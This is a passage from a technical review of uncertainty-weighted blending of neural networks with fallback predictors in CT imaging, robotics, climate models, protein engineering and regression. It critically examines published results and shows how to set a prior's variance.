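Medical imaging allows a finer test, because the weight can change from one pixel to the next. A CT scanner measures how much X-ray radiation passes through the body along many lines, and a program reconstructs an image from these measurements. Wang (2026), in *ELECTRIC*, uses a network to propose an image and to estimate its epistemic uncertainty at every pixel. The reconstruction $x$ then minimizes

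$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j c_j\big((Ax)_j - p_j\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_r \lambda_r\,(x_r - \gamma_r)^2$$

Here $p_j$ is a measurement, $c_j$ is its precision, and $(Ax)_j$ is the value that the image $x$ would produce. The network proposes $\gamma_r$ for pixel $r$, and $\lambda_r$ sets how strongly the reconstruction follows that proposal. In the blend, the learned image is the network's prediction and the measurements are the fallback, although Wang calls the learned image a prior.

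The strength at each pixel depends on the epistemic uncertainty $u_r$:

$$\lambda_r = \lambda_{\min} + \frac{\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min}}{1+\kappa u_r}$$

Exact precision weighting would use $1/u_r$. This version has an upper and a lower limit, and the constant $\kappa$ controls how quickly the weight falls between them. The lower limit preserves some of the network's influence even where it is uncertain, which is necessary because the measurements don't determine every detail of the image.

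Wang trained the network on 72 image slices from seven patients, tuned the settings on an eighth patient, and tested on 17 slices from two others. The images came from real scans, but Wang simulated the low-dose measurements. Filtered back-projection, the standard direct method, served as a baseline.

| Method | RMSE (× 0.01) | Mismatch with the measurements (ideal is about 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered back-projection | 4.97 | not reported |
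| Learned image alone | 1.48 | 1.29 |
| Tuned fixed strength | 1.56 | 0.86 |
| Adaptive strength | 1.46 | 0.90 |

The adaptive strength had a 6% lower error than the fixed one and did better on all 17 slices. However, slices from the same patient are similar, so this is effectively evidence from only two patients. The fixed strength was also a weak baseline, since it did worse than the learned image alone. The adaptive method reduced the error by only about 1% compared with that image, though it agreed much better with the measurements. The uncertainty was only moderately correlated with the errors, with a median rank correlation of 0.32 across the test slices.

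In an earlier pilot without a trained network, the adaptive method had about 2% higher error than the tuned fixed strength. The pilot's uncertainty estimate came from repeated simulations of measurement noise, so the uncertainty was mostly aleatoric and the pilot was a poor test of epistemic weighting.

Wang sees robustness as the method's more distinctive benefit. In the pilot, deliberately setting the strength too high, at 1,000,000, raised the fixed method's error by 8.8% and the adaptive method's by 0.7%. But this comparison favors the adaptive method, because its setting rose only about threefold from its tuned value of 300,000, while the fixed method's rose tenfold from 100,000. The adaptive method also treats the setting as a maximum, and it used only half of it at a pixel of median uncertainty. A fairer test would raise both methods' average strength by the same factor.

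## What happens when the combined output drives a robot or a simulation?

When a robot acts or a simulation takes a step, the output helps determine the next input. A small error can move the system into a state unlike the training data, where the network's next error is larger. In several experiments, falling back on a hand-written controller or a physics model stopped errors from compounding in this way. With robots, this worked even though the fallback performed much worse on average than the network.

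### How errors feed back

Suppose $d$ measures how far a system's state is from the training data. At each step, the surrounding physics removes 10% of $d$, and the network's error adds to it. If the error is always 0.1, $d$ settles at 1. If the error grows with distance, as $0.1 + 0.15d$, then

$$d_{t+1} = 0.9\,d_t + 0.1 + 0.15\,d_t = 1.05\,d_t + 0.1$$

and $d$ grows without limit. Starting from zero, it passes 20 after 50 steps and 260 after 100.

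A gate that switches the network off whenever $d$ exceeds 2 stops this growth, provided that the fallback adds no error. But $d$ then hovers around 2, because the network pushes it up again whenever the gate reopens. With a limit of 0.5, $d$ hovers around 0.5, so switching the network off early prevents drift that a later switch would only keep from growing. The drawback of switching early is that real fallbacks add errors too.

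Tests on recorded inputs can miss this problem. Near the training data, $d$ is close to zero, so a network whose error grows with distance looks as good as one whose error stays at 0.1. Kwa, Clark and colleagues (2022) warn in *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model* that corrections that work well over a single time step can still make a climate simulation drift or become unstable.

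Feedback can also help. If the fallback moves the system back toward states like those in the network's training data, the network's next predictions improve, so the fallback may be needed only briefly.

### Fusing ten learned policies with a controller

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The result is a policy, a network that turns sensor readings into actions. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, combine ten such policies with a hand-written controller. At each moment, their algorithm does the following:

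1. Each policy gives a mean and a variance for every action, such as the robot's forward speed.
2. The algorithm merges the ten outputs into one Gaussian with the same overall mean and variance.
3. It runs the controller on many copies of the sensor reading, each with a little simulated sensor noise, and takes the mean and variance of the resulting actions. If the standard deviation is below a minimum $\sigma_d$, which the user chooses, it uses $\sigma_d$ instead.
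4. It multiplies the two Gaussians, which gives the precision-weighted average from earlier.
5. It draws an action from the result.

The controllers barely reacted to sensor noise, so the prior's variance was usually the minimum, a constant that the user had picked.

The second step uses the deep-ensemble formula from earlier, which adds the average of the ten variances to the disagreement between the ten means. Rana and colleagues treat the whole sum as epistemic uncertainty, but the ten variances are exploration noise. Their training method, soft actor-critic, rewards each policy for keeping its actions somewhat random so that it keeps trying new ones. If the ten means are identical but each policy's exploration noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the controller's standard deviation is also 0.5, the policies get only half the weight.

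One task was to drive a robot across an arena full of obstacles. The controller steers as if the goal attracted the robot and the obstacles repelled it. It is cautious, but it oscillates between obstacles and can get stuck. The table shows the results in simulation, where a run fails if it takes more than 500 steps. In success weighted by path length, a failed run scores 0, and a successful run scores closer to 1 the closer its path is to the shortest one.

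| Method | Score, training arenas | Steps, training arenas | Score, unseen environment | Steps, unseen environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 0.299 | 462 | 0.273 | 401 |
| Policies alone | 0.958 | 141 | 0.780 | 185 |
| Fused | 0.958 | 104 | 0.909 | 149 |

In the unseen environment, adding the controller raised the policies' score from 0.780 to 0.909, even though the controller alone scored only 0.273. It helps in navigation because its weaknesses differ from those of the policies. The controller is slow but rarely does anything dangerous, so it can take the robot through a place where the policies would fail and then return control to them. In a single prediction, a component this weak should get little weight.

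The researchers then ran the system on a real robot in a cluttered office, without further training. The policies alone collided on both test routes. The controller finished in 274 and 277 seconds, a tuned standard navigation program in 263 and 258, and the fused system in 135 and 117. The policies' uncertainty rose where they had collided on their own, and the fused action moved toward the controller's. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two routes.

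In the second task, a seven-joint arm had to reach a target while staying in positions from which it could easily move in any direction, as measured by a manipulability score. On the real arm, the controller and the fused system both reached 98.2% of targets, compared with 78.6% for the policies alone. The fused system's average manipulability was 0.084, a third higher than the controller's 0.063. None of the deployment tests included a threshold gate or a fixed average, so they show that combining the two helps but not how much the precision weights contribute.

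### What the controller contributes during training

Rana and colleagues also used the fused action during training, when the untrained policies would otherwise have acted almost at random. For training, they did compare their method with one that ignores uncertainty, an earlier method of theirs that shifts control from the controller to the policy on a fixed schedule. The table shows how far each method's final policy improved on the controller.

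| Training method | Navigation | Reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-weighted fusion | 116% | 282% |
| Fixed schedule | 109% | 229% |
| Learned correction added to the controller | 95% | 110% |

Uncertainty weighting clearly helped with reaching but helped only a little with navigation. It may have had a larger effect on safety. In a navigation test with one fixed start and goal, the fused system finished training without a collision, while every other method that used the controller had several. When the researchers moved a trained robot to an unfamiliar arena, its uncertainty rose and the controller took over most of the steering. Performance dropped toward the controller's level, then recovered as the policies learned the new arena.

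The policies could learn from a poor controller. When the controller drove straight at the goal and ignored obstacles, the policies still learned to outperform it, though more slowly than with the standard controller. The straight-line controller also collides with things, so it doesn't keep the robot safe during learning. With a controller that acted at random, the policies learned nothing in the available time.

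Training was more sensitive to the controller's assumed standard deviation, $\sigma_d$. Actions ranged from −1 to 1, and values of $\sigma_d$ between 0.5 and 1 worked best. With much smaller values, learning failed because the controller dominated and the policies rarely tried their own actions. Training then relied on estimated values for untested actions, and such estimates tend to be too high. With values above 1, learning failed because the policies always counted as more certain than the controller, even before training. One likely reason is that outputs between −1 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 1.

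The ensemble was also overconfident at the start of training, because the untrained networks all output values near zero and their predictions barely differed. This lasted only a few updates. Rana and colleagues suggest preventing it with the randomized prior functions described earlier.

### Switching off learned corrections in a climate model

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns, often more than 50 kilometers wide. Thunderstorms and other small processes are too small for this grid, so the model approximates them with formulas called parameterizations. Kwa and colleagues trained networks to correct the resulting errors in a model with 200-kilometer columns, using a detailed simulation with a 3-kilometer grid as the target. Correcting temperature and humidity reduced the errors in average rainfall. When they also corrected the wind, temperature errors grew within seven days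 and the simulation eventually became unstable.

Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, made the wind corrections usable by adding a gate:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(X) + \eta(x)\,g(x)$$

Here $x$ is the state of one column, $X$ is the state of the whole atmosphere, $f$ is the physics, and $g$ is the learned correction. The detector $\eta(x)$ is 1 if the column looks familiar and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried two kinds:

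- A range check calls a column familiar if its temperature at each of 79 altitudes lies within the range found in the training data.
- A one-class support vector machine measures how similar the column is to selected training columns, and calls it familiar if a weighted sum of the similarities reaches a cutoff. The researchers set the cutoff at the lowest sum for any training column.

Neither detector uses the network's own uncertainty, and neither does the distance gate in the table tennis simulator. The table shows one simulated year for each setup, with root mean squared errors against the detailed simulation. The support vector machine in the last row uses humidity as well as temperature.

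| Setup | Columns with correction off | Temperature error (K) | Rainfall error (mm/day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics alone | 100% | 2.09 | 1.78 |
| Correction without wind, no detector | 0% | 1.86 | 1.43 |
| Correction without wind, support vector machine | 2.5% | 1.97 | 1.49 |
| Correction with wind, no detector | 0% | crashed after 38 days | crashed after 38 days |
| Correction with wind, range check | 36% | 5.15 | 3.57 |
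| Correction with wind, support vector machine | 40% | 1.58 | 1.40 |
| Correction with wind, support vector machine with humidity | 51% | 1.53 | 1.24 |

The detector helped mainly by making a better but unstable correction usable. It slightly worsened the results of the correction without wind, which was already stable.

The range check prevented the crash, but its temperature error was more than twice that of physics alone. It switched off nearly as many columns as the better detector, so the difference came from which columns it switched off and when. One weakness is that it checks each altitude separately, so it can miss a column whose temperatures are ordinary at every altitude but whose combination of temperatures never occurs in the training data.

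Late detection made the problem worse. In the run that crashed, air high above the equator warmed steadily before its temperature shot up. The range check flagged this air only after it had become hotter than anything in the training data. From then on, the check kept the warming from growing but didn't reverse it, and nearly every column at the equator stayed flagged. The late gate in the example above behaves similarly, with $d$ hovering at the limit. The support vector machine flagged the change much earlier, and the warming never developed. A version with a looser definition of similarity flagged it late and left the same lasting error as the range check.

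Sanford and colleagues also varied the detector's cutoff and found the lowest errors when it flagged 40% to 60% of columns. Flagging fewer leaves corrections active in unfamiliar air, where their errors build up, while flagging more removes useful corrections and brings the results closer to those of physics alone.

The best share is probably so high because the researchers continually pulled the coarse model toward the detailed one in the simulation that produced the training data. This kept the coarse model's air realistic, but a freely running simulation isn't pulled back in this way. In runs with wind corrections, flagged columns soon covered 40% to 70% of the globe, although the standard cutoff flags none of the training columns. A model with a smaller gap between training and use should need fewer flags. The runs also covered the same year as the training data, so they don't test how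 the detector would behave in a warmer climate.

### From compound parameterization to current climate models

Climate modelers had used this kind of fallback long before. *Neural network approach for robust and fast calculation of physical processes* (Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and colleagues, 2008) calls it compound parameterization. To save computing time, one network imitates a slow physical formula. A second network predicts the first one's error, and the climate model runs the original formula wherever the predicted error is too large.

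In *Compound Parameterization for a Quality Control of Outliers and Larger Errors*, Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and Belochitski tested this on the calculation of how sunlight heats the atmosphere, which the network performs about 20 times faster than the original formula. The check made medium and large errors about ten times rarer. Over a 40-year simulation, the model usually used the formula at only 0.05% to 0.1% of grid points, so it lost almost no speed.

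This rate is hundreds of times lower than in Sanford and colleagues' best runs, partly because the network had an easier task. It only had to reproduce a formula that always gives the same output for the same input, so the errors come entirely from the network and none come from noise. The formula is also the exact answer by definition, so falling back to it only takes more time, whereas falling back in Sanford and colleagues' model restores the errors that the network was trained to remove.

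Some models need the check more than others. Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and colleagues (2008), in *Neural Network Compound Parameterization with a Quality Control of Larger Errors*, report that their climate model often tolerated the network's occasional large errors without the check, while an ocean wave model with a learned component couldn't stay stable for even a few hours. They explain that such errors are hard to avoid because no training set covers every rare combination of the network's hundreds of inputs, and climate change keeps producing new ones. The second network can also be wrong about inputs unlike its training data.

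The fallback can also require more computation than in this example. Song, Roh and Park (2021) found in *Compound Parameterization to Improve the Accuracy of Radiation Emulator* that returning to the original formula considerably increased the computing time of a weather model over Korea.

A recent version replaces the switch with a gradual mix. Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, trained a network to represent storm clouds, using data from one climate model, and ran it in another, called ICON. The network predicts its own error along with its output. If the predicted error is at percentile $q$ of those on the validation data, the network's share is

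$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{q - p_0}{p_1 - p_0}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. ICON's conventional formula supplies the rest. With $p_0 = 10$ and $p_1 = 60$, a predicted error at the 35th percentile gives the network half the weight.

The predicted error includes both kinds of uncertainty. It is large where training examples are scarce and where storms are inherently variable, as in the moist tropics. Part of the fallback is therefore due to noise rather than a lack of data.

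With these settings, the network's average share would be 35% on data like the validation set. In ICON it was 67%, so the network predicted smaller errors in an unfamiliar climate model than in the one it was trained on. ICON may contain more easy cases, but Heuer and colleagues suspect that the network is overconfident there. If so, the mix gives the network too much weight in unfamiliar conditions, where the weighting was meant to limit its influence.

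The table shows the error in average rainfall at each latitude, in millimeters per day.

| Scheme | One-year run | Twenty-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional formula | 0.491 | 0.382 |
| Network alone | 0.600 | 0.459 |
| Mix | 0.387 | 0.380 |

Over one year, the mix had a 21% lower error than the conventional formula, but the researchers had chosen the settings that gave the lowest error on this measure. Over twenty years, the advantage almost disappeared.

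The mix also didn't make the model stable, and the original versions all failed after 1.5 to 3 years. For the twenty-year runs, Heuer and colleagues retrained the networks with random noise added to their inputs, which trains a network to react smoothly to small changes. After that, the model ran for twenty years even when it used the network without the conventional formula.

Other groups also report stable simulations. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (Lin, 2025) found that several quite different networks, some inspired by entries to a public competition, now run stably in a low-resolution climate model. In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026), Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues ran the ICON climate model for a decade with a learned model of how cloud droplets and ice form. They attribute the stability to physical constraints and repeated testing inside the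 running climate model, though the network hasn't yet reduced the climate model's average errors. A fallback is no longer the only way to prevent a crash, so its value increasingly depends on whether it improves accuracy.

### A legged robot that can walk without vision

A four-legged robot with a depth camera can jump gaps and climb platforms, but glare or a covered lens can make it fall. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, trained such a robot to fall back on walking by feel, using only its joint positions and body motion. The training has two stages:

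1. In simulation, a teacher policy receives an exact map of the ground. On ordinary terrain such as slopes and stairs, the researchers hide the map in 40% of cases, so the teacher also learns to walk without it.
2. A student policy learns to imitate the teacher using camera images. It estimates the ground's shape from them, along with a variance for that estimate. The researchers corrupt some images, and for these the student copies what the teacher does without a map.

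A separate gate network takes the variance, the ground estimate and the robot's proprioceptive data, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It is trained with labels that mark which images were corrupted. When the score is low, the gate replaces the ground estimate with zeros.

The student learns the variance from the size of its own errors, much as other networks learn a noise estimate, and not from disagreement between networks. For example, the variance also rose when the robot was in midair over a gap and could no longer see the edge, although the image was undamaged. The gate is closer to a detector of damaged images than to a general measure of unfamiliarity. It missed 3% of affected moments with the kinds of damage used in training, but 24% with two new kinds, stripes and patches that resembled reflections.

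In simulation with badly damaged images, the robot crossed 99% of ordinary terrain on average. A version without the variance and the gate crossed 85%, and one whose teacher had never practiced without the map crossed none. So most of the benefit came from practicing without the map, and the variance and gate together added a smaller but clear improvement. On the real robot, Wang and colleagues tried six kinds of disturbance, including a flashlight and a waving mirror. Only 7 of 180 trials failed, all on stairs, and motion blur caused 5 of those failures.

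Schäfers and colleagues' simulated car, described earlier, also does not use its camera input when the network is too uncertain about a traffic light. Unlike the robot, it has no separate driving behavior to switch to.

### Hazards of switching and averaging

A hard switch can make a robot's movements jerky. *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots* (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2021) reports that an earlier system, which turned a learned correction on and off according to its uncertainty, produced noisy control signals. Partly for this reason, Rana and colleagues chose a weighted average. Gradual switching made less difference in Sanford and colleagues' climate model. The temperature error was between 1.45 and 1.61 K, depending on the form of gradual switching, compared with 1.58 K for the hard switch.

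Wang and colleagues deliberately gave the legged robot a gate that is either fully open or fully closed. The robot's teacher was trained only with a complete map or no map, so a partly weighted ground estimate would be an unfamiliar input. To prevent flickering, the gate closes when the score falls below 0.5 but reopens only when it reaches 0.8. If the score wobbles between 0.45 and 0.55, the gate closes once and stays closed.

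Averaging two safe actions can also produce an unsafe one. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead. The policies steer left with an action of −1 ± 0.2, and the controller steers right with 1 ± 0.2. The precision-weighted average is 0 ± 0.14, so the robot drives straight into the obstacle, even though the combined action has less uncertainty than either input. Rana and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest keeping both options in a mixture of Gaussians. The robot would then also have to stick to its choice for a while. If it picked a side at random for each of its 100 commands per second, the turns would cancel out and it would still go almost straight.

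Their method has a related problem because it weights each action separately. For example, the policies might output a high speed and a sharp turn, while the controller outputs a low speed and no turn. If the policies' uncertainty is low for the speed but high for the turn, the robot drives fast and straight, a combination that neither the policies nor the controller produced.

In a climate model, if two heating profiles each conserve energy in a column, any weighted average of them does too, because conservation of energy is a linear condition. This holds only if the weights are the same for every altitude and variable, as in Heuer and colleagues' mix.

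Even a perfect fallback can start too late. A vehicle moving at speed $v$ that can slow down at a rate $a$ travels $v^2/(2a)$ before it stops. Rana and colleagues' office robot moved at no more than 0.25 meters per second, so at $a = 1$ m/s² it could stop within about 3 centimeters. A car at 10 meters per second with $a = 5$ m/s² needs 10 meters, so if its uncertainty rises only when it is 5 meters from an obstacle, no controller can stop it in time. The fallback therefore has to take over while it can still recover, which may be well before the network's predictions become bad. Sometimes there is no such time, as when a legged robot loses its vision in the middle of a jump and can't return to walking. Wang and colleagues tested damaged images only on terrain that the robot can cross without seeing it.

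## What if the prior predictor is wrong, and how strongly should it count?

Moving a prediction most of the way toward the prior predictor helps only where the prior is more accurate than the network. How far the prediction moves depends on the prior's variance, which represents how large the prior's errors are expected to be. Most formulas and simulators don't come with a variance, so the user has to set it. The user can estimate it from labeled data, but most labeled examples lie near the training set, and the prior matters most far from it.

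Suppose the network's errors far from its data have a variance of 25, and the user gives the prior a variance of 1. If the prior's variance is right, the blend's mean squared error is 0.96. If the prior is off by 10 in that region, the prior's mean squared error is 100 and the blend's is about 92, almost four times the network's. The blend then beats the network alone only if the prior's stated variance is above (100 − 25)/2 = 37.5, a standard deviation of about 6. This follows from the condition derived earlier for an overconfident network, with the two predictors swapped. Setting the prior's variance too large can't make the blend worse than the network alone, but it gives up much of the protection a good prior provides.

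### Setting the variance from validation data

Nisonoff and colleagues chose the prior's variance with a grid search. They tried a range of values and kept the one with the highest marginal likelihood on the validation set, which is the probability density that the blended model gives to the validation labels after averaging over the possible function values. In the notation used earlier, the search maximizes

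$$\sum_i \log \mathcal{N}\big(y_i;\ \mu_{\mathrm{blend}}(x_i),\ \sigma_{\mathrm{blend}}^2(x_i) + \sigma_0^2\big)$$

over $\sigma_{\mathrm{prior}}^2$, or over both of the stability prior's variances.

This likelihood contains little information about the prior when the network is accurate at the validation points, because the network then gets nearly all the weight whatever the prior's variance is. Suppose the labels have no noise, and the standard deviation of the errors at the validation points is 0.1 for the network and 1 for the prior. With 100 validation points, the correct prior standard deviation of 1 gives a log-likelihood only about 0.4 higher, on average, than a wrong value of 3, and the wrong value would score higher by chance about a third of the time. But the choice matters a great deal far from those points. Where the network's standard deviation is 5, setting the prior's to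 1 gives the network a weight of 0.04 and the blend a mean squared error of 0.96. Setting it to 3 raises the weight to 0.26 and the error to 2.29.

The prior's errors may also differ between the two regions. Most proteins with one or two mutations still work, so a prior that predicts zero is much less accurate on them than on proteins with ten mutations. The search then sets the prior's variance too high and gives it too little weight. The solubility index could instead get too much weight, because the researchers rescaled it to fit the training and validation labels, and its errors may be larger on new kinds of molecules.

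Nisonoff and colleagues point out that their validation data resembled the training data, not the test data. They suggest splitting the labeled data so that the validation proteins have more mutations than the training proteins.

### Holding out data by distance

A protein engineer can also set the prior's variance using the split described earlier, training on single mutants and validating on double mutants, and then retrain the network on both. The network is less accurate on double mutants it hasn't seen, so the likelihood there depends more on the prior. If the network's errors in the example above had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the average advantage of the correct setting across 100 points would rise from 0.4 to 8.6.

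The prior's errors may still change beyond two mutations. Suppose a protein's brightness is 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and each mutation independently has a 0.8 probability of leaving it working. The mean squared error of predicting zero is then the fraction of proteins that work, which is 0.80 for single mutants, 0.64 for double mutants and 0.11 for proteins with ten mutations. Suppose also that the network's errors at ten mutations are unbiased with a variance of 1, and that the network estimates this variance correctly.

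| Data used to set the prior's variance | Prior's variance | Network share at ten mutations | Blend's MSE at ten mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single mutants | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Double mutants | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Proteins with ten mutations | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Validating on double mutants helps, but the blend is still worse than predicting zero, which has an error of 0.11. The engineer could instead extrapolate the trend in the prior's error, which falls by a fifth from one mutation to two. Continuing at that rate gives the right value at ten mutations, but this means trusting a trend drawn through two points.

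Holding out distant data also removes the most varied examples from training. *FLUXtrapolation*, a 2026 benchmark for predicting ecosystem fluxes such as a forest's uptake of carbon dioxide, recommends that validation data resemble the intended extrapolation while leaving enough data to train a good model. It holds out either one year or 20 measurement sites, about a tenth of the total. With GB1, a much larger share would have to be held out. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) uses a standard division of that dataset with 424 training variants, all within two mutations of the natural protein, and 8,309 test variants with three or four. Only four positions vary, so at most 76 of the training variants are single mutants, and holding out the double mutants would leave less than a fifth of the data for training.

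Recent studies have examined how well validation works under such shifts. They use it to choose networks or training settings rather than prior variances, but the difficulty is the same. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) trained 48 networks at a time on problems in chemistry and biology, then compared the networks' ranking on validation data with their ranking on the shifted test data. The rank correlation was 0.44 to 0.77 for molecular properties, but 0.01 and −0.10 for two protein datasets. In the second protein dataset, every test protein was fitter than the fittest training protein, so no split of the training data could have reproduced the whole shift.

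A bad choice matters more in some cases than in others. In five of six searches in *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), the setting that did best on familiar validation images was not the best on at least one unfamiliar test set, although the differences were small. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) found that validation data resembling the target became more important as the training set grew, starting at around a million examples.

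Holding out whole groups gave a disappointing result in a direct test. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) compared two rules for choosing among 64 training settings for image classifiers. The ordinary rule picks the setting with the best accuracy on held-out images from all the known groups together. The alternative takes the 16 best settings by that measure, trains each with one known group left out at a time, and picks the setting with the highest average accuracy on the left-out groups minus the standard deviation across them. Zaveri developed the alternative on two benchmarks and fixed it before testing it on two others.

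Across 14 new target groups, the alternative was better by an average of 0.1 percentage points (95% interval −0.7 to 1.0). It did better on five groups and worse on nine, ranging from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. The known groups evidently don't always differ from each other in the way they differ from a new group. Holding out double mutants might work better, because distance in mutations has a clearer order than image groups do, but these results are a reason to test that first.

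### Checking the prior against labels

Where labels exist, a user can check whether the prior's errors are as large as its variance implies. Statisticians call a clear mismatch prior-data conflict. If the prior is unbiased and its variance is right, a label should differ from the prior's prediction by an amount with variance $\sigma_{\mathrm{prior}}^2 + \sigma_0^2$. With $n$ labels, the average

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\big(y_i - \mu_{\mathrm{prior}}(x_i)\big)^2}{\sigma_{\mathrm{prior}}^2(x_i) + \sigma_0^2}$$

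should be close to 1. For independent Gaussian errors, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.2 with 50 labels. A value of 4 would therefore be a clear conflict, with differences about twice as large as expected.

The signs of the differences help identify the cause. If most labels lie above the prior's predictions, the prior is biased, and learning its residuals may work better than raising its variance. If the signs are mixed, raising the variance is the natural correction. Closely related proteins tend to share errors, so labels for 50 of them may provide much less evidence than 50 independent labels. The check is also too lenient if the user has already fitted the prior to the same labels.

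Where there are no labels, a user can only compare the prior with the network, and a large gap between them doesn't show which one is wrong. Suppose the prior predicts a brightness of 0 for a group of proteins with ten mutations, and the network predicts 10. The true values could be near 0 or near 10, with every labeled protein having the same brightness in either case. Any method that uses only those labels will set the same prior variance in both cases, so it must be badly wrong in at least one.

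*LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (Langseth, Hellton and Hammer, 2026) makes the same argument about moving a model from one population to another. Data from the first population can't show which relationships will carry over to the second. Cross-validation doesn't solve this, because it trains and tests on different parts of the same population.

A few distant measurements can give a rough estimate of the prior's typical error. If the errors are independent, even five proteins with ten mutations each would usually be enough to distinguish a typical error of 1 from one of 5, since the average squared error would be around 1 in the first case and 25 in the second.

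### The no-harm selector

In some problems, a user can check a learned model's answer without knowing the true one. In an inverse problem, the goal is to infer a hidden cause from its measured effects, such as the location of heat sources from temperatures at a few points. An answer must reproduce those temperatures and obey the equation for heat flow, and the user can check both. Proteins with ten mutations have no comparable equation, so a user can't check predictions about them this way.

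Katende (2026), in *No-Harm Physics-Informed Inverse Learning with Residual-Calibrated Uncertainty*, uses such checks to decide between a learned answer and a conventional baseline. Each answer gets an error radius, an upper limit on its distance from the truth:

$$R = C\,\big(r_{\mathrm{data}} + r_{\mathrm{physics}} + r_{\mathrm{boundary}} + \delta\big)^p$$

The first term in the brackets is the mismatch with the measurements, the second is the violation of the physical equation, and the third is the violation of the conditions at the boundary or the start. The last term, $\delta$, is a limit on the measurement noise. The selector accepts the learned answer only if

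$$R_{\mathrm{learned}} \le R_{\mathrm{baseline}} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the user chooses. Otherwise it returns the baseline.

The radius depends on the assumption that the problem is stable, meaning that within some class of reasonable answers, any answer that nearly fits the measurements and the physics is also close to the truth. The constant $C$ and the exponent $p$, which is at most 1, determine how close. When the task is to recover an object's starting temperatures from later ones, $C$ becomes large and the radius too wide to be useful, because heat spreads out and very different starting patterns soon produce almost the same temperatures. If the assumption is false or $C$ is too small, the radius guarantees nothing.

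Even with valid radii, the theorem guarantees "no harm" only in the sense that the selected answer's error is at most the baseline's radius plus the tolerance. The selected answer can still have a larger error than the baseline. For example, if the learned answer has a radius of 4.9 and an actual error of 4, and the baseline has a radius of 5.4 and an actual error of 1, the selector accepts the learned answer. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the modified radius used in the numerical tests, which gives the physics violation a small weight and adds a penalty for unfinished training.

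Katende ran 21,000 trials of recovering a source in the Poisson equation, which can describe steady heat flow. Katende made the "learned" answers by adding controlled errors to the true answers, not by training networks, so the trials test the selector and not any learning method. The tolerance was zero.

| Decision | Learned answer more accurate | Learned answer not more accurate |
|---|---|---|
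| Accepted | 1,221 | 14 |
| Rejected | 11,499 | 8,266 |

Only 14 of the 1,235 answers the selector accepted, about 1%, were worse than the baseline. But it also rejected about 90% of the learned answers that would have been an improvement.

The trials covered 840 combinations of noise, number of measurements and error in the learned answer. In 799 of these combinations, the learned answer's radius was typically larger than the baseline's, so the selector was supposed to fall back to the baseline. It accepted only 1.6% of the learned answers there, and 0.07% of trials ended with a worse answer than the baseline. But the learned answer was more accurate in 59% of those trials. The main obstacle was the physics check, which led the selector to reject the learned answer in all 15,750 trials where it was even slightly inconsistent with the equation, although the learned source was more accurate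 in about 61% of them.

A tomography example had the same result. The learned image had a relative error of 1.9% and was closer to the truth than the baseline, but the selector rejected it because its radius was 7.9, against the baseline's 6.5. Rejecting good answers may be acceptable when a bad one would do serious harm, but otherwise the user gives up many good answers to avoid a few bad ones.

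### Priors from language models

Many problems have no simulator or established formula. For these, a user can ask a language model how each feature should affect the outcome, for example how a house's age should affect its price. In a linear regression, the answers become a prior for the coefficients. These coefficients give a prediction for every input, so they serve as a prior predictor, and training adjusts them to better fit the data.

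In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) audited this practice on small datasets. They asked two language models for a mean and standard deviation for each regression coefficient, then trained regressions on as few as 20 examples and compared the results with those from priors centered on zero.

One test used New York house sales from May and June 2026, too recent for the language model to have memorized. With 20 training examples, the language model's prior reduced the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best prior centered on zero. The advantage shrank to 2.2% with 50 examples and was gone by 100.

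The results were less consistent on 18 further problems, which Zou and Liu picked with a rule fixed in advance and tested with only the smaller of the two language models. With 20 examples, the prior clearly reduced the error on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%. It made little difference on eight and increased the error on four, by 8.8% to 57%. One of the four was Air Quality, where the error rose by 17.5%. Two others were artificial datasets whose descriptions didn't match the process that generated them.

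The language models' stated uncertainties were a poor guide to these failures. Intervals that should have contained 95% of the coefficients contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of them. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased questions and models from different companies, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. Someone who treated the answers as independent would therefore become very confident in a shared mistake. Much of the error came from the models giving each feature's effect alone, while a regression coefficient is the effect with the other features held fixed. For example, larger houses tend to have more rooms, so the number of rooms can be strongly related to price but add little once the size is known.

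Zou and Liu therefore kept the language model's means and let the training data set the prior's variance, again by maximizing the marginal likelihood. At the maximum, the variance $\tau^2$ satisfies

$$\tau^2 = \frac{\lVert \hat\beta - m \rVert^2}{\gamma}$$

where $m$ contains the language model's coefficients, $\hat\beta$ the fitted ones, and $\gamma$ is the effective number of coefficients that the data determine. The farther the data pull the coefficients from the language model's values, the larger the variance becomes. This reduced the harm on Air Quality from 17.5% to 4.3%. In a test with randomly chosen true coefficients, where the language model had nothing useful to contribute, it also cut the harm about fourfold compared with a standard zero-centered prior. The protection had a small price, since the language model's own standard deviations gave errors 0.5% to 2.5% lower on three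 benchmarks where its means were good.

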